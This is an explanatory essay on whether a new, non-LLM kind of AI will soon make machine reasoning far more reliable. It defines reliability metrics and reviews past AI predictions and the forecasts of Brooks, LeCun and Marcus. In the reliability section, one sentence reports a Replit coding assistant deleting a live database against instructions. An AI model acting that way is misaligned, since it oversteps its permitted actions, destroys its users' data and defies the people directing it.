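# When will a new kind of AI make machine reasoning far more reliable? Past predictions, base rates and the evidence

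## What exactly is being predicted

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. These models write fluently, pass professional examinations and solve hard mathematics problems, but they also confidently state falsehoods and make mistakes partway through long arguments. Some researchers blame the models' architecture, meaning the computations a model performs and the way information flows between them. They expect a different architecture to make machine reasoning far more reliable, and a few of them, most famously Yann LeCun, have given dates.

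Interest in alternatives is widespread. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for its panel on the future of AI research. Of those who answered its questions on making AI systems more factual, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures important or very important, more than for any other approach on the list. Respondents could think this research important without predicting that it will work. A prediction such as "a non-LLM breakthrough will fix reasoning within five years" is also vague, since it could refer to a new component or a new kind of system, a modest gain or a huge one, a paper or a product.

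### How a language model works

A model handles text as tokens, chunks that can be as long as a word or as short as a letter. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Sebastian Raschka's late-2025 survey of alternative designs, gives the example of a model asked to choose among New York, New Orleans, Mexico City and Panama City. If the first token is "New", "York" and "Orleans" become likely continuations and "City" becomes unlikely, because each prediction depends on the tokens before it.

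The network consists of layers of simple units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Most leading models use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, scores how much each token in the text matters to each other token. A text of n tokens needs n × n scores, so doubling its length quadruples the computation. This is the main reason engineers look for other kinds of layer.

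The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts its weights whenever it predicts wrongly. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, as with mathematics and code, and penalises others. The AAAI panel explains that a language model reconstructs a memory from scattered pieces each time instead of fetching it from a fixed store.

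More recently, developers have trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows two responses to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a strained justification. The reasoning system worked through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, that these steps are still generated text. The steps do not necessarily record the computation that produced the answer.

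### False facts and bad steps

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. A reasoning error is a step that does not follow from what came before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses one word for both, but two of its examples need different fixes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, was asked for Kalai's birthday three times and gave three different dates, all wrong. It was also asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives that word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly answered 1. That method cannot produce a birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern. A model that did not learn the date in training has to look it up or abstain,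 which means answering that it does not know.

Yu and colleagues make the same point with a calculation that starts from a retrieved value. The repair starts at the value's source if the value has no support. If the value is right but the arithmetic is wrong, the repair starts at the arithmetic and includes any later steps that reused the bad result. Valid reasoning can also start from a false premise. Yu and colleagues cite work on graph colouring, a puzzle about giving linked points different colours. In that work, models invented links and then reasoned coherently about the wrong graph. A proof checker, a program such as Lean that verifies every step of a formal proof, would accept that derivation if someone entered the invented links as premises.

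Reasoning errors and factual errors overlap, however. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,500 problems to two small models and used a much larger model to find the faulty step in each failed solution. Where the fault was factual, the larger model rewrote the fact as a separate question, and the researchers put it to the small model on its own. The small model answered correctly in nearly 70% of these cases. This suggests that a better reasoning process could prevent some factual errors, though the figure may not carry over to the leading systems, because the two small models were tiny by current standards and another language model did the judging. Factual errors can affect reasoning too. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that written reasoning can help a model recall facts, but that reasoning containing a false fact leads to the right answer less often.

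Whether training for reasoning makes models worse on facts is unsettled. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, though this is disputed for models that went through a complete post-training process. Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison in which one controlled change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability. Most studies compare whole systems that differ in data, rewards and much else. A new architecture could therefore improve step-by-step reasoning without improving recall of facts such as birthdays, and a forecast about "reasoning" has to state whether that would count.

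### Four readings of "non-LLM"

On the loosest reading, the breakthrough is a new type of layer inside an otherwise familiar language model. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, two Chinese models of 2025 that Raschka describes, keep attention in one block out of four. The other three use a layer that needs less computation because it updates a running memory of fixed size instead of building the n × n table. Both models still predict the next token, and their designers mainly wanted to process long texts more efficiently.

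A second group of researchers would change the training goal. Text diffusion models learn to restore tokens that the developers have hidden at random, and can fill in many positions at once. Words filled in independently may not fit together, as in "New City" for a travel destination, so these models refine the text over several rounds. World models learn to predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. LeCun's alternative is of this kind. A new goal does not require a new network. LLaDA, a diffusion model, uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 with one restriction on attention removed.

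Another possibility is a hybrid system, in which a language model proposes answers and a symbolic checker, a program that applies explicit rules, rejects any that break them. AAAI notes that Amazon's cloud business already supports such checks. In AAAI's survey questions on reasoning, 61.8% of respondents thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

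Under the strictest reading, the new kind of AI must have no language model at its core. One example is the Tiny Recursive Model of October 2025, which has only 7 million weights and works on grid puzzles such as Sudokus and mazes by repeatedly improving its own answer. It is still a transformer, so "non-LLM" and "non-transformer" are different claims. A language model made entirely of newer layers would be a non-transformer but still an LLM.

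The same event could count as a success under some of the four readings and not others. In September 2025 researchers released the Code World Model, which has 32 billion weights and learned, besides ordinary text, to predict the state of a program after a line of code runs, for example the new value of a variable. If a successor made a tenth as many errors as every other model, a forecaster who had predicted a new training goal would claim success. One who had predicted a new layer would not, because the network is a standard transformer. Neither would one who had predicted that language models would be replaced, because the system writes one token at a time. Raschka would call it a "world model-augmented LLM". Whether it would count under the checker reading is debatable, because the model's best scores came from generating several programs and choosing among them with automatically written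 tests.

Taken literally, "other than an LLM" rules out the new layer and the checker, because both still rely mainly on a language model. The Code World Model is a borderline case because its training kept next-token prediction and added prediction of program states.

### What "far more reliable" has to mean

Engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean several things by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate consistency (the same outcome on repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches results) and safety (limits on the damage when something fails). Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A useless system can look reliable on some of their measures. They score consistency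 of outcome on a single task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, which gives 0 to an agent that succeeds half the time and a perfect 1 to an agent that always fails.

Counting errors has the same weakness, since a model that always answers "I don't know" never errs. The usual cure, from a field called selective prediction, is to track two numbers:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

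risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

The model that always abstains has zero coverage, and its risk is zero divided by zero, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats as undefined. In a less extreme example from *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first is wrong on 0.05% of all questions and the second on 8%. But the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it is most confident about.

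The measured drop in errors between two models can depend heavily on whether errors are counted over all questions or only over those each model answered. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The error rate fell almost threefold over all questions, but only from about 76% to 54%, a factor of 1.4, over the questions each model answered. Neither ratio shows how o4-mini would have done if it had abstained on the half of the questions it was least sure about.

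A usable test therefore fixes the questions and the share that each system must answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific claims, reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage, and those levels would work here too. At 80% coverage, each system answers the 80% of questions on which its confidence is highest, and the new system passes if its risk is at most a tenth of the best language model's. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If it withholds 200 answers at random, it drops about 40 wrong ones and keeps 160 errors in 800 answers. Its risk is still 20%, although errors over all questions have fallen to 16%. If half of the withheld answers are wrong, 100 errors remain in 800 answers, a risk of 12.5%. The new system could then make at most 10 errors in its own 800 answers.

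With coverage fixed, as Zhang and colleagues show, risk can fall in only two ways: the system answers better, or it gets better at choosing which answers to withhold. The second does not require a new architecture. Across nine pairings of model and dataset, an average of 59% of the answers withheld using a crude confidence score were wrong. A stronger method, which samples several answers and measures how far they agree in meaning, raised that to 85%, matching a model trained specifically to abstain. The language model in the comparison should have the best such filter available, or the new system will get credit for an improvement that engineers could add to the old one.

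Kalai and colleagues suggest a different control, stating the penalty for a mistake in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. This suits users who know how much harm an error would do them. Fixed coverage gives a cleaner ratio between two systems, which a forecast of "far more reliable" needs.

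The factor of ten is a convention, and a factor of five would also be a large change. The choice of questions matters more. Errors on problems that supply every necessary fact would come from bad reasoning steps, while errors on problems that rely on recall could also come from false facts, so the two sets need separate scores. An error rate also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average for that reason, and they mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions.

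### Four conditions

Predicting a breakthrough that changes what people use means predicting four things: the idea appears, a system built on it matches the best models, that system cuts errors by a large factor, and companies deploy it widely. The chance that all four happen by a given date is no higher than the chance of the least likely one. Predicting only that the idea will appear is a far weaker claim.

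The idea behind the breakthrough may already exist. LeCun published his alternative in 2022. Forms of attention that need less compute date from 2020 or earlier. Raschka recalls that they reduced accuracy and were not widely adopted, but developers revived them in 2025 by combining them with ordinary attention. If a breakthrough is dated from first publication, that date could be years before anyone noticed it.

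To match the best models, a new kind of AI must handle a wide range of tasks and catch up with systems that improve in the meantime. The Tiny Recursive Model does very well on its puzzles, but developers have to train it again for each kind of task. Raschka compares such models to pocket calculators and LLMs to general-purpose computers.

A system can match the best models and still be unreliable. A design meant to lower costs, for example, would succeed if it made the same mistakes for less money. A narrow system can also make very few errors on its one task without matching the best models overall.

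Deployment has to be wide and lasting. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, released its M1 model in June 2025 with a form of attention that needs less computation. A few months later it went back to regular attention for M2, explaining that M1's kind had worked on ordinary prompts but done poorly on reasoning and on conversations of several turns.

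## How predictions of the next paradigm fared from the 1950s to 2017

A paradigm here is the main method used to build the strongest general AI systems at a given time. Since the 1950s, people have often predicted that the next one was near or would take over by some date, or that a rival method had no future. Some predicted the right event but the wrong year. Others backed a method that failed to become the paradigm, or dismissed one that later did.

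### The right event at the wrong time

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), which Simon had given as a speech in Pittsburgh the previous November. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that a computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in a chapter on Simon, of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

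Simon had little evidence for his predictions, and he warned in his speech that there were still very few successful examples. Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the speech, including this warning. One program could tell two printed characters apart, another proved theorems, one played checkers moderately well, and several could play chess at a basic level.

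None of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an old question in algebra, which on a generous reading fulfilled the prediction about a theorem. Most theories in psychology are still not written as computer programs.

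In 1998, when a computer scientist asked Simon for a reference for his predictions, he replied by email that they were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He was arguably right about the direction of progress, at least in chess and mathematics, but his ten-year timeline would have misled anyone who planned around it.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar mistake in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2021 some programs had matched specialists in tests that each covered one kind of scan, but hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the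 reading of images. He had combined two predictions, that a system would match the experts at one task and that hospitals would then need fewer experts, and good test results could confirm only the first.

### Bets on a losing method

In the early 1980s the promising new method was the expert system, a program that applies rules written down by human specialists. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives figures from a standard textbook. By 1986 the expert system R1, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

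In 1981 Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) reports that expert systems proved brittle, often failing in new situations, because the specialists relied on common sense that they had never put into the rules, and that the Fifth Generation project ran into similar trouble. The project ended after ten years without producing intelligent computers.

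This was a mistake about method. The approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics or probability, as a history column in Communications of the ACM points out, whereas most AI products now rely on statistical patterns in large amounts of data. Still, expert systems did useful work, and Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial products and had little to do with human-level AI. Some insiders were sceptical at the time, including the researcher Drew McDermott, who warned at a 1984 panel of an "AI winter", a collapse of funding after disappointed hopes. One arrived about five years later.

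Capsule networks were a bet on a particular method, with no date attached. Hinton, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst published them in October 2017 as an alternative to the image networks of the time, which discarded much of the information about where the parts of an object lay. A capsule is a group of units that together encode whether a feature is present and what its position, size and tilt are. It sends its output to whichever higher-level capsule best matches it, so a nose and a mouth count as a face only if their positions, sizes and tilts fit the same face. The design did very well on handwritten digits, including overlapping ones, but lagged behind the best conventional networks on small colour photographs. At the same conference that December, a team from Google presented the transformer. Transformers later spread from language to images, while capsules remained a research topic.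 Hinton was right that the image networks of 2017 could be improved on, but the design that succeeded them was the transformer rather than the capsule.

### Methods dismissed too early

Neural networks spent decades out of favour. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported on a US Navy demonstration of Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's networks. The Navy expected that the machine would one day walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence", but the report gave no date for this.

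In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved how limited such machines were. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose that it should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, this requires

w₁ > t, w₂ > t, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t and t ≥ 0,

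where the last two conditions keep the unit off when both inputs are on and when neither is. But the first two give w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t is at least t, so the third condition cannot hold. No choice of weights works. A second layer of units solves the problem, but Minsky and Papert suspected, without proving it, that adding layers would be fruitless. The textbook that Muehlhauser quotes reports that funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing. The critics were right about Rosenblatt's machine and wrong about its descendants.

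The same thing happened again in the 1990s, after researchers had learned to train networks of several layers with backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Hinton recounts in a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, that by the late 1990s most serious machine-learning researchers had given up backpropagation for support vector machines, a rival technique that needed less skill to use, gave repeatable results and had a better theory.

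Hinton describes two bets from 1995. Larry Jackel, who led a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both men lost. Vapnik made his bet even though banks were already processing cheques with a network that Yann LeCun had built at Bell Labs. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* cites an estimate that it read more than 10% of US cheques at one point. In 2012 a neural network by Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field shifted towards neural networks.

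Hinton's explanation is that computers had been thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets had been hundreds of times too small, and networks had begun training with badly chosen weights. He was on the winning side and had reason to prefer this account, but the later success of much larger networks trained on much more data supports it. Vapnik's objections applied to the networks of 1995, but he wrongly assumed that their performance would not improve.

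### Counting dated predictions

A few famous cases are too small a sample to show how predictions usually turn out. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median where a source reported many experts' answers.

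The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Even so, 34% of the predictions labelled expert and 39% of the rest put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that this is near enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to check the prediction during the researcher's career. The paper also tested the joke that experts expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found no support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

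The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts predict no differently from laypeople, was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace pointed out that the public data had no column for who was an expert. The paper had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. An AI researcher who argued from a model was therefore counted as a non-expert, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil was counted as both. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by type of predictor.

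| Predictor | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, and a few more entries could shift these shares. Still, they suggest that people who were trying to build general AI expected it sooner than their colleagues did. The table can't show whether this is because they had better information or because optimists choose to work on the problem.

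*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeats the mistaken finding about experts but adds detailed case studies that do not depend on it. One covers the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. The organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They were as well qualified as anyone alive and planned carefully, but the problems were far harder than they expected. Another covers Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, who in 1965 predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and explained why ambiguity and context would defeat the programs of the day. He was largely right, but he went too far when he suggested that digital computers were near their limits.

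A reader in 1965 could not have judged whom to believe from credentials or a well-made plan. Armstrong and colleagues think a track record is a better guide, and they compiled one for Kurzweil. They split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, allowing two extra years for the predictions to come true. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false and the rest impossible to classify. Armstrong and colleagues consider this impressive because many of the statements were specific. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had counted 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147 predictions as correct.

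Armstrong and Sotala also separate "grind", which needs only money and known kinds of work, from "insight", which needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Project managers can predict fairly well how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to date. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. Forecasting a new AI architecture seems to require forecasting insight, unless the idea already exists and lacks only computing power and data. It can be hard to recognise in advance when that is the case. In 1995 neural networks seemed to lack a theory, but in Hinton's account they lacked faster computers and more data.

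### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traces overconfidence about AI to four mistaken assumptions. One is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so any success is a first step toward the general kind. Computer chess is a good example. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history according to which early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". Deep Blue later won at chess but could do little else. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was rather dismissive of the victory, as Communications of the ACM recalls. But Mitchell also lists as an example a description of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, as a "step toward general intelligence". GPT-3's successors now write software and prove theorems.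 Some first steps do lead to broader abilities, and knowing about the fallacy doesn't help identify which ones will.

People also assume that what is easy for humans is easy for machines. Expert systems are the clearest case, because their builders could write down a specialist's reasoning but not the everyday understanding behind it. Simon, whom Mitchell quotes as an example of this mistake, partly avoided it in 1960, when he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve working in rough, unpredictable surroundings or dealing with others face to face.

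Another source of confusion is what McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", naming a program after the ability its author hopes it has. The name "perceptron" suggests perception, and the Navy's list of expected abilities went beyond that. In this case the fallacy explains the publicity but is a poor guide to the method's prospects, since Rosenblatt's general approach eventually succeeded.

The fourth assumption is that intelligence resides entirely in the brain and needs no body. One of Mitchell's examples is Hinton's remark that the largest networks had billions of connections while the brain has trillions, and that hardware engineers would close the gap. The history of neural networks is evidence against her view. Larger networks, more data and faster chips brought most of the progress that the sceptics of the 1990s had not expected, and those networks had no bodies. She may still be right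 about household robots, but a forecast about reasoning does not obviously depend on whether intelligence needs a body.

Mitchell's four fallacies explain why people expect too much of AI, but not why they expect too little, as in Vapnik's bet or Minsky and Papert's doubts about extra layers. Anyone who judged predictions in 1995 by her list alone would have found many reasons to distrust the enthusiasts for neural networks, but no reason to distrust their critics.

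### Which predictions survive

The famous failures are a biased sample, and it is unclear what some of the predictions meant or whether they were made at all. Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" appears in Mitchell's history as a plain forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser found that it comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep, which makes its meaning less clear. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article's author, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of the robot he was describing. Armstrong and Sotala's dataset includes an entry under Darrach's name.

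Both optimists and sceptics about AI can quote Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Mitchell quotes him in 1961 expecting something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser quotes him in 1963 saying that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Shannon also suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine whose components work in groups, with no single component having a simple function. Neural networks have this property, although they run on ordinary digital chips. His suggestion was among the best predictions of the period about method, but a collection of dated predictions would leave it out because he gave no date.

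Muehlhauser thinks sceptics may also have been less motivated to write about how fast the field would move, and most early AI papers don't discuss it. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is consistent with this. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Nearly three-quarters therefore correctly expected no such machine by 1992. Armstrong's procedure reduces a survey like this to its median answer and gives it the same weight as one enthusiast's guess.

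Who collected the forecasts also matters. Of the 65 forecasts by individuals that Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation with roots in that circle of futurists, had assembled the original list. A search that began among machine-learning researchers might have found different forecasts.

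Timing also biases the sample. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions whose dates had passed, all of them wrong. None could have been right, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. A 1970 prediction of human-level AI by 2030 could not yet have failed. The 15 failures were therefore bound to be the shorter-range predictions, so their resemblance to the rest is weak evidence about whether the rest will fail.

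We can't calculate a failure rate for forecasts of new AI methods from the early record, because nobody knows how many such forecasts people made, and the ones that came true quietly are the least likely to appear in a history. The record does show that experts made large errors, both optimistic and pessimistic. It also shows that a forecaster can be right about a method but wrong about the date by decades, which is a reason to judge the two separately when someone predicts a successor to language models.

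A fairer test must fix the full list of forecasts before anyone knows the answers. Levermore (2023) could do this for a 2016 survey because its respondents had all answered questions about the same milestones. Few such lists exist for the larger questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the field still lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against.

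## Dated predictions that language models or transformers would be replaced

Since 2018, several well-known researchers have predicted dates for the end of deep learning, language models or the transformer. Few of these forecasts had an agreed judge, so the forecasters have often decided for themselves whether they were right.

### Brooks and the "next big thing"

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and once directed MIT's main AI laboratory, published *My Dated Predictions* on 1 January 2018 and promised to review the list every year until 2050. Brooks (2018) wrote that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration, and he meant his dates as a corrective. He predicted that the "emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" would happen no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that it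 would be something people were already working on and had published papers about, and that anything described as the next big thing before 2023 would not succeed.

New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks has been making predictions* (2022) quotes Brooks's reasoning, four years later, that there had always been a next big thing in AI. Neural networks had filled that role three times, and Bayesian inference, constraint programming and heuristic search had all been contenders. This rough base rate is better evidence that something new will come along than that it will do so in any particular period.

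Brooks counts the prediction as a success. In January 2024 he wrote that the next big thing had "definitely showed up in 2023" and was clearly LLMs, although a year earlier he had thought it might be a combination of neural and symbolic methods. He also noted that the paper introducing the transformer came out in 2017, before his list. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits that he was lucky on the date and had no idea in 2018 that the next big thing would be LLMs.

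The obvious objection is that LLMs are deep learning, since they are many-layered networks trained with backpropagation. Brooks had set himself a strict standard in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when he wrote that his prediction concerned something that would "replace Deep Learning, as the go to hot topic in AI". He said all the candidates so far looked like derivatives of deep learning, and the ones he named included transformers and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). LLMs are both. If such derivatives were all he got, he wrote, he would "probably have to give [himself] a bad grade".

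Brooks evidently expected the field to move from deep learning to a different method, which it has not done. Two neighbouring entries in his 2018 list support this interpretation. One predicted press stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, and the other predicted that investors would learn, no earlier than 2021, that a company needed more than "X + Deep Learning". "Beyond" can also mean "after", and LLMs did become the topic everyone talked about, but that reading is hard to square with the other two entries. He was right about the timing of the next wave of excitement and that the papers already existed, but so far wrong about deep learning giving way. On the strict reading, the prediction stays open until the end of 2027.

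### Brooks's forecast for 2036

In March 2025 Brooks made five more forecasts, covering 2026 to 2035, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. On neural computation, he predicted small but impactful academic work on "neuralish systems" that go well beyond the linear threshold units developed by 1960. He added, "Clear winners will not yet emerge by 2036 but there will be multiple candidates."

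Brooks's forecast is about the kind of artificial neuron used in AI systems, not about LLMs in particular. Linear threshold units work like Rosenblatt's perceptron. Transformers and nearly all of their rivals consist largely of descendants of such units. If another arrangement of the same units displaced the transformer next year, the forecast would be unaffected. It would be wrong only if a system built from a different kind of artificial neuron clearly won before 2036. The forecast fits his view, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, that research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. It is less than a year into its ten-year window, and Brooks plans to review it every January until 2037.

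He expects that useful deployments of LLMs will surround them with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", most of which has not been invented yet, and that companies will compete over those mechanisms. He therefore seems to expect that language models will still be in use in the 2030s and that developers will make AI more dependable by adding machinery around them.

### LeCun's three to five years

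LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that the LLM paradigm had a shelf life of perhaps three to five years. He predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs, at least not as the central component of an AI system. He expected a new paradigm of architectures without the weaknesses he saw in LLMs, which included poor reasoning and planning, no lasting memory and little understanding of the physical world.

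The window for LeCun's forecast runs from January 2028 to January 2030, so the forecast cannot yet have failed. In December 2026, nearly two years after he made it, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still run on LLMs. The phrase "central component" makes the forecast easier to test than most. LeCun would still be right if future systems used a language model only to put their conclusions into words. He will have been wrong if the leading assistants of January 2030 still do most of their reasoning with an LLM, even if laboratories have promising alternatives. He and Brooks both expect other machinery to be added to the language model, but Brooks expects it to constrain the model, while LeCun expects it to replace the model as the central component.

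LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company to develop world models, his proposed alternative to LLMs. He has restated his view at least twice since. New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) quotes a January 2026 *New York Times* article in which he argued that the industry would eventually hit a dead end after spending hundreds of billions of dollars. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so progress with LLMs could not refute this version of his prediction.

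*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), published by Brown University, reports a lecture LeCun gave in April 2026. He said that today's systems manipulate language and so "fool us into thinking they are smart". He again spoke of five years, but hoped at best to be "on a good path" to human-level intelligence by then. That moves the horizon to 2031 and softens the claim, since a researcher can be on a good path while everybody else still uses LLMs. Human-level intelligence is also a harder goal than the one he set at Davos, so he has not strictly withdrawn the earlier forecast. That forecast is best scored by its January 2025 wording and deadline, because a horizon that stays five years away would never come due.

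### Marcus's running score

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. He argued that bigger networks would not be enough to produce trustworthy AI, and that developers should combine neural networks with symbolic methods. He did not say when progress would stall or when the two approaches would be combined. If the title was a forecast that deep learning would soon stop improving, it was badly wrong, because most of the abilities that made LLMs famous came later.

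Marcus's dated predictions are mostly about what LLMs would fail to do by the end of a given year. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, no massive advance, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. The following January he reviewed the list and judged that it had held up. GPT-5 was not released until August 2025. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained at large scale to write out its reasoning, and it did far better than GPT-4 on hard mathematics and code. Marcus had not said what would count as a "massive advance", so it is unclear whether o1 was one. Kurzweil rated his own predictions much more favorably than volunteers did, which is a reason to be careful with forecasters' scores of their own predictions.

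In July 2025 Marcus claimed a larger success, writing that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, two leading models, had "accidentally vindicated" the combination of neural and symbolic methods because they did better when they could write and run ordinary computer code. He has a point, since a program that executes exact rules is a symbolic component and does prevent arithmetic slips. But developers added this tool to an LLM without replacing it, and the LLM still decides what code to write and what to do with the result. The episode therefore supports Marcus's case for combining the two methods more than his claim that LLMs had no room left to improve.

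At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet that an independent person could settle. He bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The result won't show whether a new architecture is necessary, because Brundage could win with an LLM or any other kind of AI.

### State space models
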